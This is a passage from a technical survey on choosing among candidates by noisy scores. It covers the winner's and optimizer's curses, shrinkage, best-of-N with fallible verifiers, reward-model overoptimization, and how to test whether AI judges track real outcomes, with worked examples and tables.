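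Suppose there are 16 candidates and both variances are 1. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 averages 1.77, so perfect selection would give a quality of 1.77. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the top score averages √2 × 1.77, or 2.50. Half of the variance is real, so the winner's quality averages half of that:

| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Quality of a random pick | 0 |
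| Quality of the top-scored candidate | 1.25 |
| Quality of the best candidate | 1.77 |
| Score of the top-scored candidate | 2.50 |

The chosen candidate's score is twice its true quality, yet the selector's recovery is 71%. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates, from 0.73 with four to 1.77 with 100. In this model, the chosen candidate's true quality grows by the same amount, so drawing more candidates still helps. With heavier-tailed errors, true quality can stop rising or even fall.

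Whether the overstatement matters depends on what the score is for. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, points out that regret depends only on which option someone picks, not on its estimated value. A user who just needs one of the 16 candidates can therefore ignore the overstatement, but needs the corrected score to decide whether the winner is worth a nine-hour run or should replace a program already in use.

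*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) bounds the overstatement without assuming anything about how quality varies. The winner's error can't exceed the largest of the K errors, so for normal errors with standard deviation s, the average overstatement is at most s × √(2 ln K). For the 16 candidates above, the bound is 2.35, compared with the actual 1.25. The effect also occurs when candidates are run, as long as the measurement is noisy. The paper studies searches for a better harness, the software that surrounds an agent's model, where the error in a harness's score from one run over 48 tasks has a standard deviation of 0.023. Picking the best of eight such scores could overstate the winner by up to 0.047 on average, and averaging four runs per harness would halve that bound.

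### When some scores are less reliable than others

If all the scores are equally reliable, correct shrinkage multiplies each by the same h. The order stays the same, and so does the choice. Unequal reliability can change the choice, as in this example with two candidates from a pool whose quality has mean 0 and variance 1:

| Candidate | Score | Error variance | Share that is real | Expected quality |
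|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

A has the higher score, but B is the better choice.

Choosing by raw score systematically favours candidates like A, because their scores spread more widely and so take more of the top places. With these variances, 6.7% of the unreliably scored candidates score above 3, compared with 0.36% of the reliably scored ones, although both groups are equally good on average. A candidate that scores exactly 3 has an expected quality of 0.75 if its score is unreliable and 2.40 if it is reliable. Unreliable scores are also more common at the bottom of the list, but this does not offset the harm when the selector keeps only the top candidate.

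Learned selectors are likely to have this problem because they are less accurate on candidates unlike their training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports that best-of-N picks more atypical answers as N grows, and that the reward model is unreliable on those answers. An extreme form of the same problem led the planner to send a point into an unfamiliar wall.

A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, who showed that if the reliability of estimates varies enough between options, picking the option with the highest score can be predictably wrong. An extreme score is then a sign that the estimate is unreliable.

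Shrinking a score correctly also requires the right mean. Suppose A used a new method whose programs have an average quality of 1 instead of 0, with the same variance. Its expected quality would be 1 + 0.25 × (2.0 − 1), or 1.25, and A would be the better choice after all. Marking down every unfamiliar candidate can therefore lead to rejecting good ones.

### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

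The best-known early account of the effect concerns bidding for oil leases. Thaler (1988) traces the *winner's curse* to a 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. They argued that the highest bidder for a lease tends to be a company that has overvalued it. Even if the companies' estimates are right on average, their estimates for the leases they win are too high. Thaler suggests demonstrating this in class by auctioning a jar of coins. The average bid will probably be below the value of the coins, and the winning bid above it.

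*On Competitive Bidding* used a model to support the engineers' hypothesis and extend it to more general conditions. According to *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, the curse gets worse with more uncertainty about the prize and with more bidders. These correspond to the error variance and the number of candidates in the model above. But the bidders all estimate the value of one prize, while a selector estimates the values of many candidates.

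Harrison and March (1984) applied the idea to organizations in a paper on "postdecision surprises". An organization that picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect some disappointment, even without rival bidders. Rasmusen (1992) used the same reasoning to defend managers who seem too cautious. If profit estimates contain unbiased errors, a project that looks unusually profitable probably has an error in its favor. A manager who rejects a project that looks clearly profitable may therefore be right that it would earn nothing.

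*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name in decision analysis. Smith and Winkler start with three options that are all worth zero, each with an estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment, which is the chosen option's estimate minus its true value, is also 0.85.

Disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, since the best one then wins without much luck. The original paper overstated how fast this happens because of an error in its simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) put right in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*:

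| Separation between true values | Chance of picking the best option | Expected disappointment | Figure in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

At a separation of 1, the choice is right almost three times out of four, but the winner's estimate is still too high by about half a standard deviation.

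Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior beliefs about what such options are usually worth, then pick the option with the highest resulting expected value. In the normal model, this is the shrinkage described above. If the prior is right, the chosen option's value matches its adjusted estimate on average. The statistician Andrew Gelman says in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that he published a similar analysis a year after theirs. Both papers use hierarchical models, which can use the whole set of estimates to determine how much to shrink each one.

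### What a more accurate judge is worth

The same model shows how many extra candidates it takes to make up for a weaker selector. Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure for a judge of programs, first has to become a correlation ρ between score and quality. The conversion goes as follows:

1. Take two candidates and subtract one's quality and score from the other's. The difference in quality and the difference in score also have correlation ρ.
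2. Two normal quantities with correlation ρ behave like the shadows of a randomly pointing arrow on two lines, where the angle θ between the lines satisfies cos θ = ρ.
3. The shadows point in opposite directions for a share θ/π of the arrow's possible directions. In those cases, the judge picks the worse candidate.
4. The judge's accuracy is therefore p = 1 − θ/π, which equals 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

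In the example with 16 candidates, ρ is 0.71, so that selector would be right on 75% of pairs.

Lee and colleagues prove that the expected quality of the pick exceeds the average candidate's by

gain = ρ × σ × e_N

where e_N is the expected largest of N draws from a normal distribution with variance 1. They note that this is the breeder's equation from genetics, which predicts how much a herd improves when a farmer breeds only from the best animals. Since e_N grows very slowly, from 1.42 at N = 8 to 2.51 at N = 100, extra candidates are a poor substitute for accuracy.

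They compare two judges, one right on 61.5% of pairs, like DeepSeek-V3.2, and one right on 79.4%, like ForeCritic. The correlations are 0.35 and 0.80. With eight candidates, the better judge gains 1.14 standard deviations of quality and the weaker one 0.50. With 100 candidates, the weaker judge still gains only 0.89, and it needs 907 to catch up. Applying the formula to accuracies in between shows how quickly that number falls:

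| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation | Candidates needed to match the better judge with 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 61.5% | 0.35 | 907 |
| 65% | 0.45 | about 100 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 24 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 12 |
| 79.4% | 0.80 | 8 |

The first few points of accuracy help far more than the last few. The figure of 907 is an illustration, however, not a forecast for real agents. Lee and colleagues warn that test scores have an upper limit but a normal distribution does not, and that a pairwise judge need not give each program one consistent score. Both accuracies also exclude pairs with nearly equal results, so they are probably higher than they would be on all pairs. Even so, any model where the best of N improves slowly with N would probably give a result in the same direction.

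### Loops that keep the best-measured change

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the overstatement in self-improving systems. In each round of the loop, a language model writes four new versions of its own instructions. The loop tries each version on a small selection set of questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. The tasks were classifying questions (TREC), classifying bank customers' messages (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used for selection.

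These loops run every candidate before choosing one, but a short test is noisy, so the candidate with the best result tends to score higher than it deserves, just as the one with the best proxy score does. The variances that Hu and Tang report imply that the measured effect of a rewrite has a standard error of roughly 4 to 11 percentage points with 16 questions and 1 to 3 points with 256.

In their preregistered main experiment, the final score on a selection set of 16 questions exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, raising the held-out gain of the smaller of two models from 13.7 to 24.2 points. It made no clear difference to held-out accuracy on GSM8K.

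Bad proposals make the overstatement worse. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 4 points and the measurement has a standard error of 4 points. The loop accepts the rewrite only if the measurement is more than 4 points too high, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases, the measurement is 6.1 points too high on average, so the loop records an average gain of 2.1 points even though accuracy fell by 4.

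The effect is clearest when the starting instructions are already good, because little real improvement is left to find. Hu and Tang ran such tests with their own loop and with GEPA, an existing prompt optimizer. The gains are in percentage points:

| Search and task | Reported gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Reported gain, 256 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
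| Loop, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Loop, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

With 16 questions, almost all of the reported progress was luck. The figures for the loop are averages of only four runs, but four more runs showed the same pattern. GEPA's held-out gains were no larger with 256 questions than with 16, partly because the shorter tests let it try many more programs for the same budget. The 16-question scores therefore overstated progress even where the search did no worse.

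The normal model predicted the average overstatement well for changes accepted in the first round. With 16 questions, the observed average was 9.1 points and the predicted average was 9.0. Individual settings differed from their predictions by several points, though, and the model doesn't cover later rounds, which reuse the same questions. A version that scored well by luck on those questions keeps its inflated score, and later versions have to beat that score to replace it. This can block both harmful changes and real improvements.

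Stricter rules for accepting a change brought no visible benefit over whole runs. One rule used results from earlier pilot runs to estimate each change's true effect, and its final instructions were on average 2.1 points worse than those from simply keeping the highest-scoring candidate. Another rule picked a winner on half of the questions and required it to win again on the other half, and its final instructions were 1.6 points worse. Both differences are within about two standard errors of zero, so the rules may not have done any harm.

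Rescoring the winner on fresh questions measured progress better. Hu and Tang scored the starting instructions and the current ones on 64 questions that had not been used in the selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the loop's normal budget. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still as large as many real gains, and detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

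Fresh data removes the bias because its errors are independent of the ones that helped the winner get chosen. Scoring the same answer again with the same reward model doesn't remove it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which even separate data doesn't help. The true result is best at a medium level of treatment, but the fitted model predicts the best result at the highest level. The predicted result there is close to the true maximum, but the real one is zero. As in the wall example, the usual accuracy checks miss the error because the optimized choice lies where the model is much less accurate, so only trying the chosen treatment would reveal it.

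## When does drawing more candidates help, and when does it hurt?

In the normal model of the last section, a larger pool leads to a better choice even though the winner's score overstates its quality. This depends on what errors the selector makes and on the rule that turns its judgements into a choice. Drawing more candidates raises the chance that the pool contains a good answer, but also the chance that it contains a bad one that the selector overrates.

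### Accepting or rejecting each candidate

Suppose a verifier accepts or rejects each candidate for a task with a right answer. The system submits one of the accepted candidates at random. If there are none, it submits nothing, which counts as a failure. Three numbers describe the task:

- The solve rate p is the chance that a candidate is correct.
- The true acceptance rate τ is the chance that the verifier accepts a correct candidate.
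- The false acceptance rate f is the chance that it accepts a wrong one.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of success from these numbers, assuming that candidates for the same task are independent of each other. With a single generator, the argument has four steps:

1. A candidate is correct and passes the verifier with probability a = τp.
2. A candidate passes, whether right or wrong, with probability s = a + f(1 − p).
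3. At least one of N candidates passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N.
4. A candidate that passes is correct with probability a/s, however many others pass.

Multiplying the last two probabilities gives

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, success approaches a/s, the *precision ceiling*. For example, if p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.2, then a = 0.27, s = 0.41 and the ceiling is about 66%:

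| Candidates | Coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 5 | 83% | 61% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 66% |

Coverage passes 99% at the 13th candidate, but about a third of the submitted answers are still wrong. Eight candidates are enough to get within one point of the ceiling.

The ceiling is easiest to understand in terms of odds:

odds of a correct submission = p/(1 − p) × τ/f

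The generator's odds of producing a correct candidate here are 0.43 to 1. The verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of incorrect ones, so it multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. This gives 1.93 to 1, which is a ceiling of 66%. Halving the false acceptance rate would raise the ceiling to 79%, whereas accepting every correct candidate would raise it only to 68%. On a harder task with a solve rate of 5%, the same verifier has a ceiling of 19%.

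A system can also draw candidates one at a time and submit the first one that passes. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method needs 1/s draws on average, or 2.4 in this example. Its success rate equals the ceiling because it keeps drawing until a candidate passes. The paper expresses the method's shortfall from perfect selection in terms of τ − f. When τ and f are equal, acceptance gives no information and the ceiling is the solve rate.

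False acceptances matter less when there are few candidates. Iyengar proves that, with N candidates and a false acceptance rate of f, they lower the success rate by at most N × f compared with a verifier that accepts the same correct answers and no wrong ones. With five candidates and a false acceptance rate of 1%, the reduction is at most five percentage points.

### Asking the verifier again

Taking a majority vote over several verifier calls changes both the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers (τ) and the rate at which it accepts wrong ones (f). The vote raises the ceiling only if it increases τ/f, and it can instead lower it. Suppose each call accepts a correct answer 90% of the time. A third of the wrong answers are so plausible that each call accepts them 80% of the time, and every call rejects the other two thirds.

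A single call then has a false acceptance rate of 27%. A majority over many calls accepts nearly all the correct answers, but also nearly all the plausible wrong ones, so that rate rises to 33%. False acceptances grow by a factor of 1.25 and true ones by only 1.11, so with a solve rate of 30%, the ceiling drops from 59% to 56%.

Iyengar found that a panel of real language-model judges lowered the ceiling in this way on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, but not on the science questions of GPQA. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. More calls to such judges would mostly repeat the same mistakes.

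### Plateaus on real benchmarks

The formula applies to one task at a time, but a benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved problems from the MATH benchmark on 27% of its attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, coverage would reach 96% after ten attempts. Iyengar calculates only 61% from the measured solve rates, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second generator may not help much, since Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same problems.

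With this mixture, coverage rises for a long time as larger pools gradually include correct answers to the hardest problems. Success with a fallible verifier levels off much sooner. In the same data, coverage eventually reached 98%, while success with a majority vote over final answers stayed near 43%. The formula above doesn't cover voting, which uses no learned verifier, but voting has a similar weakness. If the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, drawing more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

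Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a limit to what resampling can achieve in programming. Their verifiers were unit tests, so their system tried each candidate, but the same formula applies to any check that passes some wrong answers. They took programs that had passed the standard tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and ran them against much larger test suites.

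Programs by weaker models failed the larger suites more often. For many of these models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt. That share is the weaker model's ceiling, so no number of samples could bring the model level with GPT-4o. These models are now old, but the comparison works for any pair, because it requires only the weaker model's ceiling and the stronger model's single-attempt success rate.

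Iyengar found that the false acceptance rate, f, rises with the generator's ability, meaning that a stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass the tests. This is compatible with the results of Stroebl and colleagues, because a stronger model also writes fewer wrong programs. In the odds formula, the gain in p/(1 − p) can outweigh the increase in f.

### When a wrong answer is worse than none

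In the formula, the chance of success never falls as N grows. But a program with a hidden bug may do more harm than no program. Suppose a correct submission is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −k, and submitting nothing is worth 0. In the first example, a submission has a positive average value only if k is below 1.93, which equals the odds at the ceiling. For any single task, then, drawing more candidates either always helps or always hurts.

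Across a mixture of tasks, there can be a best number in between. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 80%, and half are hard, with a solve rate of 2%. The verifier is the same as before, and a wrong answer costs as much as a right one is worth:

| Candidates | Value on an easy task | Value on a hard task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | −0.18 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.84 | −0.32 | 0.26 |
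| 3 | 0.88 | −0.43 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.89 | −0.76 | 0.07 |

The easy tasks gain little from drawing more than two candidates. Beyond that, further sampling mostly increases the number of hard tasks on which the selector accepts a wrong answer.

Stroebl and colleagues observed this pattern on HumanEval. They drew 200 programs per task and varied the penalty for a wrong submission from zero to eight times the value of a correct one. When the penalty was four times that value, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared. At a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. These numbers leave out the cost of computation, and including it would lower them further. At low penalties, the best number varied a lot between models, and they could not identify why.

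### Precision at the top of the score range

Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring candidate rather than a random acceptable one, so as N grows, the winner comes from higher in the score range. Iyengar proves that success approaches the share of correct answers among candidates with the very highest scores, so the selector's accuracy on all the other candidates stops mattering.

In an invented example, 60% of candidates get a low score and 10% of those are correct. Another 38% get a high score and 70% of those are correct. The remaining 2% get a top score. If several candidates share the best score in the pool, the system picks one of them at random. The table shows success for three possible levels of accuracy in the top group:

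| Candidates | Top group 95% correct | Top group 70% correct | Top group 20% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.5% | 34.0% | 33.0% |
| 10 | 74.2% | 69.6% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 91.7% | 70.0% | 26.6% |
| No limit | 95% | 70% | 20% |

The three selectors are almost the same on a single candidate, because the top group is small. With 10 candidates, the pool has an 18% chance of including one from that group, and all three selectors still give a large gain. With 100 candidates, that chance rises to 87%, and the third selector does worse than no selection.

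An accept-or-reject rule would be safer with the third selector. If the system accepted every candidate with a high or top score and picked one of them at random, its success rate could reach at most 67.5%, but drawing more candidates would never lower it. With the first selector, the same rule could reach at most 71%, far below the 95% that best-of-N selection can approach. So the better rule depends on how accurate the top scores are.

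In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used a reward model called OASST to choose among answers from several generators to the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. As N grew, accuracy improved at first and then declined, while the reward model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising, a pattern known as overoptimization.

### Measuring how hard a system selects

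Researchers often use *KL divergence* instead of N to measure how much selection changes the distribution of answers. They take the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability after selection to its probability under the generator, then average over the selected answers. A value of zero means that selection has not changed the probabilities.

For best-of-N, the probability ratio is N × F^(N−1), as in the earlier analysis of preference data, where F is the share of the generator's answers that are no better than the given one. Its logarithm is ln N + (N − 1) × ln F, and ln F averages −1/N over the answers that best-of-N returns. The divergence is therefore

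KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The divergence is 1.4 for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. The formula is exact if the generator never repeats an answer and no two answers have the same score. Otherwise it gives an upper bound. For example, a generator that always writes the same answer has a divergence of zero at any N, because there is nothing to choose between.

### A curve that rises and falls

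Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this measure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the best-known study of overoptimization. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold* model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then selected answers by proxy score and measured the result by gold score.

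With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score under best-of-N followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

R is the gain over the generator's average, and α and β depend on the proxy model. The first term is the benefit of selection, and the second is the growing damage from the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues chose this form using pools of up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on pools of up to 60,000.

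The gain peaks where the slope α − 2βd is zero, at d = α/(2β), and its value there is α²/(4β). It returns to zero at d = α/β. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.00 when d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 and about 147 candidates. The gain is already 0.90 with 16 candidates and is still 0.95 with 1,000. It returns to zero at about 24 million candidates.

With these invented coefficients, drawing somewhat too many candidates does little harm to the result and mostly wastes computation. With a less accurate proxy, the peak comes earlier and is lower. Gao and colleagues found that α and β changed smoothly with proxy size, and that larger proxies were more robust. Proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Selection gave a smaller gain with a 6-billion-parameter generator than with the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but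 the peak came at almost the same KL divergence.

The gold model makes the measurement affordable but removes a source of error that exists in practice. People's labels can differ from what they really want, and a proxy that predicted the labels perfectly would still reproduce that difference. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study. Their models were also versions of GPT-3, so the specific coefficients are now of historical interest.

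### Errors large enough to undo the selection

The simple normal model of the last section can't produce a falling curve, because in that model a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues show that much the same holds for errors that stay within narrow limits. They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and continue to score longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped being useful.

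Selection can also lose its benefit when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extremely large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the chance that a candidate's error exceeds z is 1/z² for every z above 1. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 typically raises the largest error from about 10 to about 100, while the best quality in the pool grows only from 2.5 to 3.9.

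In a large enough pool, the winner is therefore almost always the candidate with the largest error. Because the error is independent of quality, that candidate is no better on average than a random one. As N grows, the winner's proxy score keeps rising, but its true quality rises only at first, while differences in quality still influence the choice, and then falls back towards the generator's average.

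The same thing can happen on tasks with a right answer. Suppose the solve rate is 30%, each score includes a random error, and being correct adds 1 to the score. The share of correct answers at a given score then depends on how quickly large errors become rare:

| Distribution of large errors | Correct at a score of 3 | Correct at a score of 5 | Limit for very high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84% | 97% | 100% |
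| Exponential (density proportional to e^(−z)) | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Heavy-tailed (density proportional to 1/z³) | 59% | 46% | 30% |

If errors are normally distributed, a higher score makes it more likely that the answer is correct, because a wrong answer doesn't get the bonus for correctness and needs a much rarer error to reach the same score. The bonus makes almost no difference at high scores when errors are heavy-tailed. With a bonus of 1, for example, a correct answer needs an error of 99 to score 100, and a wrong answer needs an error of 100. These errors are almost equally likely, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence that the answer is correct.

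Independent scoring errors can lower the result to the generator's average but not below it. The selector does worse than a random draw only if it gives its highest scores to answers that are worse than average, as the third selector did in the earlier table. Converting scores to a scale from 0 to 1 solves neither problem, because best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores.

### How training data limits the gain

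Gao and colleagues also varied the number of training comparisons and found that more data helped, but they could not describe the effect with a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. For M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

The law comes from a simplified model. True rewards are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. Each possible answer is relevant to a given task with probability q, which represents how far the training data carries over from one task to another. The people or models that supply the data choose the pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the future task. Two limits then apply:

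1. Even with perfect knowledge of the rewards, a system that stays within a divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K).
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2qM are relevant to the task. The data gives no information about any other answer, so the system can do no better than pick the best of those 2qM. Its gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2qM)).

Aouad and colleagues also come close to these limits by comparing every pair within a group of about √(2M) answers, which gives a nearly complete ranking of the group. When K and the amount of relevant data are both large, the gain is at least about σ√(2 min(K, ln(q√(2M)))), which is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. Random errors in the labels don't change the form of the law, but they can reduce the gain when data is limited.

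They advise letting K grow with ln(qM). Since K is about ln N − 1 for best-of-N, the upper limit suggests raising N in proportion to M, while the construction suggests raising it in proportion to √M. A developer with ten times as many comparisons could then justify drawing three to ten times as many candidates. Because q is unknown, this advice doesn't give a starting value for N. The benefit of more data is also small. If q is 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the upper limit on the gain by only about 10%.

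In this model, drawing too many candidates wastes compute but does no harm. The proxy score is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so an answer outside the data gets an average score. A trained network can give such an answer a very high score, so in practice exceeding the recommended K can be harmful.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached for each M, with up to 8,192 candidates for each of 128 new prompts. They then fitted four formulas to the results. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, the shares of variation explained were:

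| Growth of the peak gain | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 99.2% |
| ln M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The gain clearly grows much more slowly than √M. The evidence for √(ln M) over ln M is weaker. With error-free labels, √(ln M) fitted better by a statistically reliable margin for the two larger proxies, but not for the smallest. When the smallest proxy learned from noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better. The experiment also used the gold scores to choose the best N, so it tests how high the peak is but gives less support to the advice on how to find it.

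### Is best-of-N a poor rule?

If best-of-N overoptimizes, another selection rule might make better use of the same scores. Huang and colleagues studied this for *expected reward*, the average true outcome of the chosen answer. They measure a selector's loss relative to a target policy, a better model whose answers the selector is meant to match. ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary answers, and C is the ratio of the target's probability to the generator's, averaged over the target's answers. For example, C is 20 if the target produces only answers from the best 5% of the generator's output, in the same proportions as the generator.

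For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss from best-of-N is at most

C/N + ε√N

The first term shrinks as the pool becomes more likely to contain an answer as good as the target's. The second grows because a reward model with a small average error can still be badly wrong on rare answers, and a larger pool is more likely to include one. Suppose the reward model is exact except on 1% of answers, which it overrates by 0.5. Its mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.25, so its root-mean-square error ε is 0.05. But a pool of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated answer, and the selector may then lose 0.5, which equals ε√N.

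With the best choice of N, this bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3) as the reward model improves, while the loss of the best possible rule shrinks in proportion to ε. If a better reward model cuts ε to an eighth of its value, the bound for best-of-N falls only to a quarter. For every N, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which best-of-N does no better than the ε^(2/3) rate. They also propose a more cautious rule whose loss shrinks in proportion to ε.

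Sriraman and Block replied to the earlier paper, which Block had also worked on, in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (March 2026). They argue that expected reward is often the wrong goal, because developers train most reward models on comparisons and never observe a true numerical reward. They instead study the *win rate*, the chance that the chosen answer is better than a fresh one from the generator, with ties counting as half. By this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any rule, up to a logarithmic factor.

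The two results rest on different assumptions:

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Expected true reward | Win rate against the generator |
| Measure of the reward model's error | Mean squared error on the generator's answers | Share of pairs of such answers in the wrong order |
| Distance from generator to target | Average probability ratio, C | How much of the target's probability exceeds a fixed multiple of the generator's |
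| Best-of-N with the best N | Not optimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-N with a very large N | Can overoptimize | Can overoptimize |

The theorems are consistent with each other. Best-of-N looks poor in cases where rare answers have very large differences in reward. Such an answer can change the expected reward a lot, but it counts only as a win or a loss in any one comparison. Win rate and average score can also favor different programs, as in the first section, where a program that won 51% of the time averaged only half the other program's score. A reward model that orders nearly all pairs correctly can therefore still lead to a large loss in expected reward.

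On tasks where every answer is either right or wrong, the two goals coincide because the win rate rises with the probability c that the chosen answer is correct. The win rate is 1/2 + (c − p)/2, where p is the generator's solve rate. According to both papers, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal on these tasks. Huang and colleagues also prove this for graded rewards if the target's probability for every answer is at most a fixed multiple of the generator's. They expect that multiple to be very large for most language models.

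For a graded task, expected reward is the better goal when it matters how bad the bad outcomes are, as it does in choosing a trading program or a robot's plan. A developer who wants readers to prefer one chat reply to another has more reason to use the win rate, although it counts a slightly worse reply and a harmful one as the same loss.

The guarantees are also too loose to be useful for choosing N with most current selectors. ForeCritic, the trained judge of programs, was wrong on about 21% of pairs. At that error rate, Sriraman and Block's bound for best-of-N already allows the win rate to fall by more than 1 with five candidates, which is impossible, so the bound guarantees nothing. Real selectors can do much better than these bounds, which must hold even when the errors fall where they do the most harm.

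## How can one test whether a selector tracks real outcomes?

The guarantees in the last section are too loose to show how well a particular selector works, so a developer has to measure it. A common test takes many candidates with known outcomes and calculates the correlation between their proxy scores and their true outcomes. But a selector can have a high correlation and still choose badly, as in this invented example:

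| Task | Candidate | Proxy score | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Easy | B | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Easy | C | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Hard | D | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Hard | E | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Hard | F | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Across all six candidates, the correlation is 0.81, but within each task it is −1, so the selector picks C and F, the worst candidate for each task. The overall correlation is high because the selector gives high scores to every candidate for the easy task and low scores to every candidate for the hard one. That doesn't help with selection, because the selector only chooses between candidates for the same task.

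### Agreement about tasks and agreement about candidates

In March 2026, Landesberg measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers by Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the dataset's reference score served as the true outcome.

The overall correlation was 0.47, which Landesberg says teams often accept as good enough. Within prompts, it was only 0.27. GPT-5 picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random selection, and its recovery was 21.0%.

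Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. From these shares, one can work out how much the ranking within prompts adds to the overall correlation:

√(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 ≈ 0.06

The other 0.41 comes from agreement about prompts. Suppose a judge gave all four answers to a prompt the average of GPT-5's scores for them. Its overall correlation would be 0.41/√0.74, or about 0.48. That is slightly higher than GPT-5's own correlation, but the judge's recovery would be zero.

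Landesberg also compared five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation ranked the judges correctly here, so it can be useful for comparing judges on the same candidates, but it made every judge look better than it was. The within-prompt correlation was within 6 points of the recovery in each case. The two are equal in the normal model used earlier, because a selector gains ρσe_N and a perfect selector gains σe_N, so recovery is ρ.

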